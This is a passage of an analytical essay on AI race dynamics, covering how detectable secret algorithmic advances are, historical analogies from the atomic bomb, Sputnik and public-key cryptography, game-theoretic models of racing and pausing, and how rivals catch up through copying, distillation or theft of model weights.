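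But a new method can come from a very small cluster. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers the original experiments behind 36 methods used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of these methods on eight H100 chips. The original experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, ran on one machine with eight older chips. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable".

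Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later checks that a method still helps in a large model. Computing requirements are also rising, and on current trends a typical new method will take about 1,000 H100s to develop by 2028. But that is still only a tenth of the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect.

An outsider who discovers a secret method may still need a large data centre to get the most out of it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with the older design it replaced. The older design needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They think most of the measured progress in algorithms came from methods like this, whose benefits grow with scale.

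Suppose a leading company with 100,000 chips finds a method that makes training ten times as efficient. It can now train a model that would previously have taken a million chips, in its existing data centres and with the same electricity bill. A rival counting chips and cooling towers would see no change. A tenfold gain would be large but not absurd, since Mertens and colleagues found that some models used computing 41 times as efficiently as others from the same developer. Their 80–90% figure doesn't rule out such a gain, because it covers only released models, and an unused method would not appear in the data.

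Katzke and Futerman are therefore probably right that a government could not build a huge project from scratch without anyone noticing. But they are too confident that outsiders could tell how far a project had got, especially if a well-known company made the advance in buildings everyone already knew about.

### When silence gave a project away

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep it secret. After German chemists split the uranium atom in late 1938, he urged physicists in the United States and France to stop publishing on fission. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. In 1940 American physicists began holding back their papers, and the names of prominent researchers gradually disappeared from the journals.

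In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, looked through some foreign journals, found no articles on nuclear physics, and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He wrote to Stalin and recommended that the Soviet Union start building one. Another clue was the American silence about his own work. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported the important discovery that uranium sometimes splits by itself, and American physicists had said nothing about it. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history site, quotes a Soviet physicist's recollection that this silence was "one of the foundations" of the Soviet belief in an American bomb project.

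Moscow would probably have found out without Flerov's letter. In February 1941 the physicist Maslov had already urged military work on atomic energy in his *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), citing research that foreign scientists had mostly published openly. Soviet spies were also sending documents from Britain by then or soon after, and Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement* dates one agent's deliveries to 1941.

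The silence hid the methods better than it hid the project. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists made their own measurement, got it wrong, and chose heavy water, which was much harder to obtain.

The same inference would work badly for AI today, because the leading companies already publish little about their methods for ordinary commercial reasons. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret breakthrough, and that a rival with one would go quiet 90% of the time. If a rival without one would go quiet only 5% of the time, as in an open science like 1930s physics, silence raises the observer's estimate to 67%. If a rival without one would go quiet 80% of the time, as in an industry that publishes little, the estimate rises only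 to 11%.

### Races against rivals who were not racing

The Allies built the bomb because they feared that Germany would build it first. The fear was reasonable in 1939, since German scientists had discovered fission and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale programme, which would have taken too long to affect the war and needed scarce labour and materials. The Allies did not know this, and spending on the Manhattan Project kept rising, reaching about 0.4% of American national income in its peak year. Allied investigators following the armies into Europe did not find papers showing that the German project had stalled until late 1944.

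The Manhattan Project carried on regardless. Gwern argues in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* that its leaders should have stopped then to ask what they would do after winning, because a successful bomb was bound to make other countries want one. Gwern asks the same question of people who want to race China to AGI, and thinks a public American success would start the Chinese crash programme they fear.

American officials made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence warned that the Soviets might have several hundred intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States hurried to close the so-called "missile gap". According to Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND,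 a new estimate in 1961 found that the Soviets had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty.

Sputnik was good evidence that the Soviets could build a powerful rocket, but little evidence of how many they had built. Similarly, an impressive AI demonstration can show that a developer has a strong model, but not whether the developer can afford to run a hundred copies or a million.

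Telling a rival the truth may not help if the rival refuses to believe it. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating, which was one reason the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Governments also make the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had estimated. Houghton, in *The Principal Uncertainty*, asks why American intelligence on the Soviet bomb failed "so badly, so completely", and whether officials' general opinion of Soviet science affected their judgement. American policymakers may have made a milder version of the same error when they were confident of their lead over China before Kimi K3 appeared.

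### A secret that others found for themselves

In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret another that unlocks it. Two people can therefore communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a second technique soon afterwards, but GCHQ kept all three men's work secret.

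Academics made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, along with essentially the technique that Williamson had found. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, which is very close to Cocks's system and became one of the foundations of internet security. GCHQ revealed its earlier work only in 1997.

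GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, but it was ahead of academic researchers for only about six years on the basic idea and four on a practical system. It made little use of either in that time. The work involved no factories or power lines for outsiders to notice, and the academics didn't know they were behind. Outsiders could likewise fail to notice an algorithmic secret in AI and still make the same discovery themselves, because several laboratories could be close to it at once, much as Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography in 2026.

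### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that on 1 September it heard rumours that someone had solved two of these problems. The same day, it set a new internal model to work on all the open ones.

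The model first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved its agents (copies of the model working on their own) from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

The rumour was wrong. It came from the work of Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. Some people had also heard that the breakthrough was Anthropic's, though the two were working together privately. OpenAI learned what they had done only after finishing its own proof and contacting them to suggest a joint announcement.

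OpenAI might have tried the problem anyway, since it says a jump in its model's performance also prompted the effort. But the belief that someone else had succeeded evidently helped, even though it was false.

It is less clear whether anything beyond the rumour reached OpenAI. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, and that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI firmly denied that their work had influenced it. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

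OpenAI said that the model behind the proof was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best released model at the time. Rivals learned from this that OpenAI had made a large advance, but not how it had done so.

### How long secrets last

Alpöge and Buckmaster had their Euler result on 15 August, and a garbled version reached OpenAI 17 days later. Moscow knew about the Allied work on the bomb within about a year of its becoming a serious programme. GCHQ's secret lasted far longer, probably because so few people knew it and they needed no special equipment.

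False beliefs about rivals can last longer than real secrets. The Allies needed more than two years to learn that Germany had given up on a bomb, and the American belief in a missile gap lasted almost four. Spies find it harder to rule out a project than to confirm one, because a spy who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. The United States lowered its estimate of Soviet missiles when satellites could photograph enough of the country to show that the missiles were not there. Satellites could also show that a rival has not built a giant data centre, but they cannot show that a company has not found a better algorithm.

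## How doubt about a rival's lead changes speed and risk

Rivals have to decide how fast to work and which precautions to skip even when they cannot tell how far behind they are. In some formal models, this doubt makes a race more dangerous, which seems natural because people who fear the worst tend to rush. In others, rivals take more risks once they know exactly where they stand.

Much of the disagreement between models comes from what they assume the players are unsure about. Finding out how capable a rival is can make a close race fiercer, but knowing that a rival has slowed down usually makes it easier to slow down too, with one exception. The models also differ in how much luck affects who wins.

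### Why knowing more can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.

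A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. With e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, teams tend to differ in skill by more than they could gain by skimping on safety.

For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 1, μ = 4 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
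|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% | 8% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 23% | 42% |

Teams are always safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team in that position expects to win half the time anyway, and cutting corners would put those wins at risk while only slightly improving its odds. A team may not know its own capability because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, AI developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is.

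A team that makes a secret breakthrough learns how capable it is. Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and the leader has a capability of 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half its capability, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore chooses 0.9, leaving a 10% risk of disaster. It can be this careful because it is probably ahead.

If capabilities are public, the leader's caution depends on the capability gap, Δ. To beat a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its chance of success falls to that level. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower gives up if the leader's safety is Δ/e or lower, so the leader chooses Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A follower with a capability of 1.6 would force the leader to cut its safety to 0.2, an 80% risk of disaster. Against a follower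 at 0.6, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

Public knowledge therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. Overall, it increases the danger when enmity is high and skill matters a lot (high μ). With private knowledge, a careless winner is possible only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². With public knowledge, the leader is careless whenever the teams are close, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge can be safer, as the last column of the table shows.

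### When luck can beat a lead

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxes this assumption for a race between two states. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the earlier model.

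Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In an example from a 2023 draft of their article, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that private knowledge is more dangerous below m = 6 and public knowledge is more dangerous above it, where m measures how decisive the race is. States that know nobody's capability, including their own, are never at greater risk than states that know only their own.

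Cutting corners improves a state's odds most when the two sides are level. If m falls, two states that know they are level see that cutting corners gains them much less, so they quickly restore their precautions. States that know only their own capability cannot tell whether they are level, so they respond more slowly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with several historical cases. The United States learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that the Soviets were slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, pushed the American satellite programme forward, and the first American satellite flew four months later. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. This is weak evidence, because few of its neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known. The supposed missile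 gap also fits the model, since the Americans built quickly because they mistakenly believed they were behind.

The early history of the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can rise. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was hard to predict how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and spending rose sharply. Edward Teller had raised an early fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown this to be improbable, but some of the project's physicists were still worried when the Americans went ahead with the first test in 1945.

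A small advantage in chips should usually win the race to AGI if more chips reliably produce better models, but a weaker laboratory has a real chance if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. So publishing everyone's capabilities may be most dangerous late in a race, when the route to AGI is clear and the leaders are close together. The leading companies' released models are already close in capability, which is a reason for caution about publishing detailed comparisons of their internal models.

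Hostility affects what a follower does with this knowledge. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, implies that a moderately hostile follower waits until it has caught up with the leader before using a risky technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model's wider result as showing that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A leader may also be able to secure restraint through an exchange. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for coming first is large, this exchange avoids a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow.

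### When a firm cannot see that its rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model that difficulty in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm keeps developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits.

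Suppose the danger is great enough that each firm would stop if the other did. If each can immediately see when the other stops, they can largely avoid the danger, because the first to stop knows its rival will notice and follow. If noticing takes time, the first to stop loses ground while its rival keeps racing and the danger continues. With a long enough delay, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choices. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

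In the simplest version, endless racing becomes an equilibrium when the average delay exceeds

(λ − α + β)/(rα),

where λ is the rate of disaster during the race, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own progress, β is how fast it shrinks with its rival's, and r is how heavily the firm discounts future profit. Fudenberg and Koh use λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, which gives 15. If time is in years, the firms could avoid endless racing even if each took a decade to notice that the other had stopped. That is very forgiving, partly because the example makes disaster so likely (63% within a year of racing) and partly because each firm knows that the other is rational.

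#### Why faster detection can backfire

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, which in practice could be a company that doesn't believe in the danger. Rational firms can now stop together on an expected date, or one can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows.

Faster detection helps the firm that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But it also makes it easier to cheat on a joint stop. A firm can keep developing past the agreed date and stop only after it has proof that its rival has stopped, but if both firms do this, neither stops.

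Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average, a joint stop is possible. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A government that cut the average detection time from three years to one would therefore make things worse, and would have to cut it below seven months to reverse the harm.

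With these numbers, faster detection does harm only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster detection never removes the possibility of stopping. Because this range is narrow, the result is a weak argument against monitoring, though it is a good reason to build trust alongside it.

The model also assumes that AI is dangerous only while firms are developing it. If having powerful AI were itself dangerous, stopping development would not remove the danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that a higher constant level of danger could then prolong the race, because firms that expect to lose everything soon have less future profit to protect.

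### Pacing, and how much a cheat can gain

Pacing means developers deliberately slow their capability gains so that safety work can keep up. The proposal became prominent in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Amodei argued for pacing in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that government limits might mainly protect the companies already ahead.

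In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would limit their own speed without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Safety work advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, a year of safety work keeps up with six months of full-speed development. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety work.

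The simplest case has the same disaster rate, λ, whenever AI is ahead of safety. As before, α and β measure how a firm's profit responds to its own progress and its rival's. The outcome then depends on how large λ is:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Both would earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even allowing for disaster.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms prefer pacing together, but a firm whose rival always races does better to race too.
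- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium and pacing is. The danger is great enough that a firm would slow down for a while even if its rival did not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between them, a firm's beliefs about its rival determine the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a slight lead faces a rival that always races, and it earns only about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing. With so small a difference, a little doubt about the rival could change the firm's choice.

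#### The advantage hidden by a delay

A firm that has promised to limit its development speed can break the promise with an internal model, and its rival may not notice for a while. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between a firm's internal progress and when its rival can see it. The cheating firm develops at speed 1 and its honest rival at speed g, so the cheating firm has gained a lead of L(1 − g) by the time the rival finds out.

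If L is six months and g is 0.5, the cheat makes six months of full-speed progress while its rival makes three, which puts it three months ahead. The rival can then speed up too, but with both firms at full speed, the gap never closes. Halving the lag to three months would halve the cheat's lead to six weeks. Faster safety work would also shrink the lead, because honest firms could then move faster. With g at 0.9, a six-month lag would give the cheat a lead of only about 18 days.

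The formula assumes that the cheat can go no faster than anyone else. That would be false if a secret breakthrough sped up the cheat's research. At twice normal full speed, six months of hidden work would produce a year's progress, and the lead would be nine months instead of three.

When λ is high enough, the firms can pace themselves however long the lag is, because cheating is too dangerous. When λ is low, they would not pace themselves even with a very short lag. In between, pacing survives only up to a certain lag. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the paper's formulas put that limit at about seven months if λ is 0.9 and a little over two months if λ is 0.7, so a six-month lag would allow pacing in the first case but not in the second. A discount rate of 3 is too extreme for a real company, since it makes a dollar next year worth five cents today, but the example shows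 that firms need faster news about each other when they think the danger is smaller. Outside evaluators working inside laboratories could shorten the lag.

This can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' result because the two firms start level and know it, so each learns from further news only whether the other has kept its promise. If firms of unknown strength opened their laboratories, they would also learn how close they were, which could set off the kind of race Armstrong and colleagues describe.

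### When accelerating pays whatever the rival does

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models a race in which two countries each decide whether to keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

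Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). Suppose A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.3 and c is 10. The gain is then 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is more than the cost. A country can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to baseline** | 70 | 48 |
| **Accelerate** | 72 | 60 |

Accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 60, although both could have had 70. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c rises to 15, a country that accelerates alone gets only 67, so neither wants to break a mutual slowdown. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating, with 55 instead of 43. This is a coordination game, because the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

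In the RAND model, a government that believes its rival has secretly accelerated should accelerate too, however large the danger c is. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that one country's acceleration brings all of c, so a second country adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two reckless countries were more dangerous than one, which seems likely.

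In another version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. A slowdown can then survive even when the prize for accelerating exceeds c, provided that slower development earns more in the meantime. The nearer AGI seems, the more it has to earn. In the example with c = 10, restraint has to bring in 0.22 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in that round, and 2 more if the chance is 50%. News of a breakthrough could therefore end a slowdown just by convincing a government that AGI was close.

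### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Governments may instead decide the danger is so great that slowing down is in their own interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how great the danger would have to be in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause and make it safe. A safe win is worth 1. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1. The model also includes the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, and a measure of uncertainty, σ.

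These quantities determine which of four "worlds" the two states are in. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each will pause only if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both pause regardless of what the other does. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with uncertainty σ = 0.1, the formulas give Preemption if C is below 1.6, Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony if it is higher. With σ = 0.2, the boundaries fall to 0.8 and 2.2. More uncertainty therefore makes a pause much easier to sustain, because states gain less by cutting corners.

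Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their equations one of the two states always wins, and σ determines only how much luck affects which one does. It is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness parameter, m, so σ = 0.1 is the same as m = 10. Oddly, a state that "pauses" can still win the race, so the pause is closer to developing AI with maximum care than to halting development.

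The formulas also show how discovering a lead could break up a pause. Suppose C is 2 and σ is 0.1. Two states that believe they are level are in Trust, so a credible agreement could hold. If they then learn that one is ahead by 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning a careful race and is willing to pause. But the follower races, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. With the same lead and σ, the follower would keep to a pause only if C were above about 3.6. A government that discovered a rival's secret breakthrough might therefore leave an agreement it would otherwise have kept.

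Roussel and colleagues' model leaves out doubt about the size of the gap, but they conjecture that such doubt would favour a moratorium. They base this on Armstrong and colleagues' results, which assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the conjecture could be wrong if luck plays a large part in who wins.

### What the models assume and what could be measured

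| Model | Players | Are they rational? | What puts everyone at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | Yes | A careless winner |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states | Yes | A careless winner or, in one version, either state |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Two firms | Yes, but each may doubt it of the other | Continued development by either firm |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Two firms | Yes | AI that is ahead of safety work |
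| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries | Yes | Either country accelerating |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Yes | A careless winner |

All six models assume that a disaster hurts everyone, and the case for restraint depends on that assumption. A government that expected an AI accident to fall mostly on its rival, or didn't believe in the danger, would have less reason to hold back. Ding's model of safety warnings covers a different danger, that a rival also takes evidence of a hazard as a sign of a lead and speeds up.

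Most of the models have only two players, but the real race includes at least three American companies and several Chinese ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra competitors usually make the outcome worse. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field is then less likely to produce a weak winner.

An experiment with human players casts some doubt on the assumption that competitors act rationally. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on their position in the race and on earlier events in the game. Their general willingness to take risks did not significantly predict their behaviour after controlling for these factors. The analyses were exploratory and the players were not running AI companies,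 but the results suggest that a leader's belief that it has fallen behind may matter more than its usual caution.

Companies could measure some of the quantities in these models now. L is the easiest, because every developer knows when it finished an internal model and when outsiders learned what it could do. Researchers could estimate decisiveness from how often the developer with the most computing power produces the next leading model, though they would have only a few years of data. They could use companies' revenues to compare the value of first and second place, but the value of reaching AGI first might be quite different.

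The danger is much harder to measure. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary enormously, and nobody can check the figure against past cases. There is also no agreed way to measure g, because safety research and AI capability would have to be put on the same scale. Until there is an agreed measure, companies that promise to pace themselves can disagree about what they promised.

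## How a rival catches up: crash programmes, copying and theft

A government or company that thinks it has fallen behind can spend more on its own research, copy what the leader has made public, or steal what the leader is keeping secret. The Soviet Union did all three to get the atomic bomb, and historians know a good deal about how much the theft helped.

### How the Soviet Union got the bomb

Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the Manhattan Project. The two most important were Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, and Ted Hall, an American physicist who offered his services in 1944 at 19. Spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's staff, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including plant designs and methods of separating uranium. One of them, Alan Nunn May, also handed over a tiny sample of uranium-235.

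The design of the plutonium bomb was one of the most valuable things they supplied. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but uranium-235 is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium. Plutonium is easier to obtain, because a reactor can make it from ordinary uranium, but it needs a much more complicated bomb in which explosives squeeze the core. Two spies supplied this design separately, which reassured Soviet scientists that it was not an American trick. This mattered because the project's leaders had reason to think Stalin would have them shot if the first test failed.

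Soviet leaders made little use of this intelligence during the war. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a bomb and put Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge. Stalin wanted to follow the American route as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. The bomb the Soviets tested in August 1949 was a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

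The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, so espionage saved two or three years. Michael Gordin doubts it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's figure is only an informed guess, but the spies probably saved some time, because checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one.

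Spies could not supply uranium ore or factories. The Western Allies had tried to buy up the world's best ore, so the Soviets seized uranium in defeated Germany, mined more in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, and used prisoners to build much of the new industry. Their low-grade ore was good enough for making plutonium, while separating enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. The stolen design used plutonium, which helped them get around the shortage of good ore. They also had physicists who could understand what the spies sent, and a country without such physicists would have gained much less.

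### How the United States answered Sputnik

The Americans could detect Sputnik without spies because it passed over the United States several times a day, sending out a radio signal. They were able to launch their own satellite four months later because an Army team led by the German engineer Wernher von Braun already had a suitable rocket. The government had first given the job to a rival Navy project, whose first attempt exploded on the launch pad in December 1957.

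The American response went well beyond satellites. In 1958 Congress created NASA and funded teaching in science, mathematics and languages, and the Pentagon set up a new agency for advanced research. But the United States had only partly caught up. Its first satellite weighed 14 kilograms, compared with Sputnik's 84, and the Soviets kept their lead in heavy rockets long enough to put the first person into orbit in 1961.

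An AI company that announces a powerful model without explaining how it works gives its rivals something like Sputnik, which politicians can use to argue for money. But a government that learns of a secret breakthrough from a spy may have to keep its response secret too, because a sudden public effort could reveal that it has a source. Stalin could run a secret crash programme more easily than an American president could in peacetime.

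### What a rival can take from an AI company

A thief can copy an AI company's model weights or learn its algorithmic secrets. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, without breaking into anything.

| What the rival takes | What it needs | What it still lacks | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Access to the file and a way to get it out | Chips to run many copies, and the method for building the next model | Isolated computers, few people with access, limits on outgoing data |
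| An algorithmic secret | Documents, a recording, or someone who knows it | Chips, data and practical skill | Telling fewer people, vetting and monitoring staff |
| Abilities, by distillation | Many accounts on a model that answers questions | A strong base model of its own, and anything the answers don't reveal | Identity checks, spotting suspicious use, not releasing the model |

#### Model weights

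A model's weights can run to terabytes, but copying them is trivial for someone with unrestricted access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Limiting how fast data can leave the building makes theft harder. At one gigabit per second, a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send. At one megabit per second, it takes six months, by which time an open-weight model might be just as good. But a company that serves millions of users has to send out a lot of data, so a thief can try to hide the weights among the model's answers.

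The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked onto the internet in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. An intruder who cannot get a model's weights may still be able to use the model, as outsiders reportedly did with Mythos in 2026.

A thief with the weights still needs chips to run the model, much as the Soviets needed uranium. If the leader runs 300,000 copies of a model that can do AI research, a thief with a tenth as many chips can run only about 30,000, though that would still be an enormous research staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, worries most about this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that if China stole such a model just as AI began to automate AI research, it could start its own cycle of rapid improvement, even if it had been far behind the day before.

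China's supply of chips is limited but growing. In the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), a committee of the US House of Representatives cites an official American estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The committee also describes ways around the shortage:

- In January 2026 the US government began considering licences for sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, and more than 400,000 of them could reach leading Chinese companies.
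- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly using about 36,000 newer Nvidia chips in Malaysia, which American export rules did not forbid.
- In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates over a scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

A Chinese thief who got hold of the weights would therefore have somewhere to run them, though probably not on the leader's scale.

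#### Algorithmic secrets

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that algorithmic secrets needed protection sooner than weights did, because companies were already working on the methods that would lead to AGI. He estimated that these secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power, whereas export controls had perhaps tripled Chinese laboratories' costs. His estimate is on the high side. If progress depends mainly on computing power, as Mertens and colleagues' results suggest, stolen methods would help less, though a rival short of chips would still value any method that let it do more with the chips it had.

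According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people in the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, but only a few dozen needed the details of any one breakthrough. Companies could vet and watch a group that small. Trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour. Unlike AI companies, though, they rarely have to worry about foreign intelligence services.

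A rival can also hire people who know the secret. This is usually legal, and new employees bring practical judgement that documents leave out. Employers could restrict sensitive work to people they consider loyal, but AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. Excluding them could backfire. During the Cold War the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build China's missiles.

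Security also slows research. Aschenbrenner points out that a company that accepts a 10% slowdown may lose ground to its American competitors, even though the country would be better off if every company accepted it. Each company therefore has a reason to adopt too little security unless the government makes all of them adopt more.

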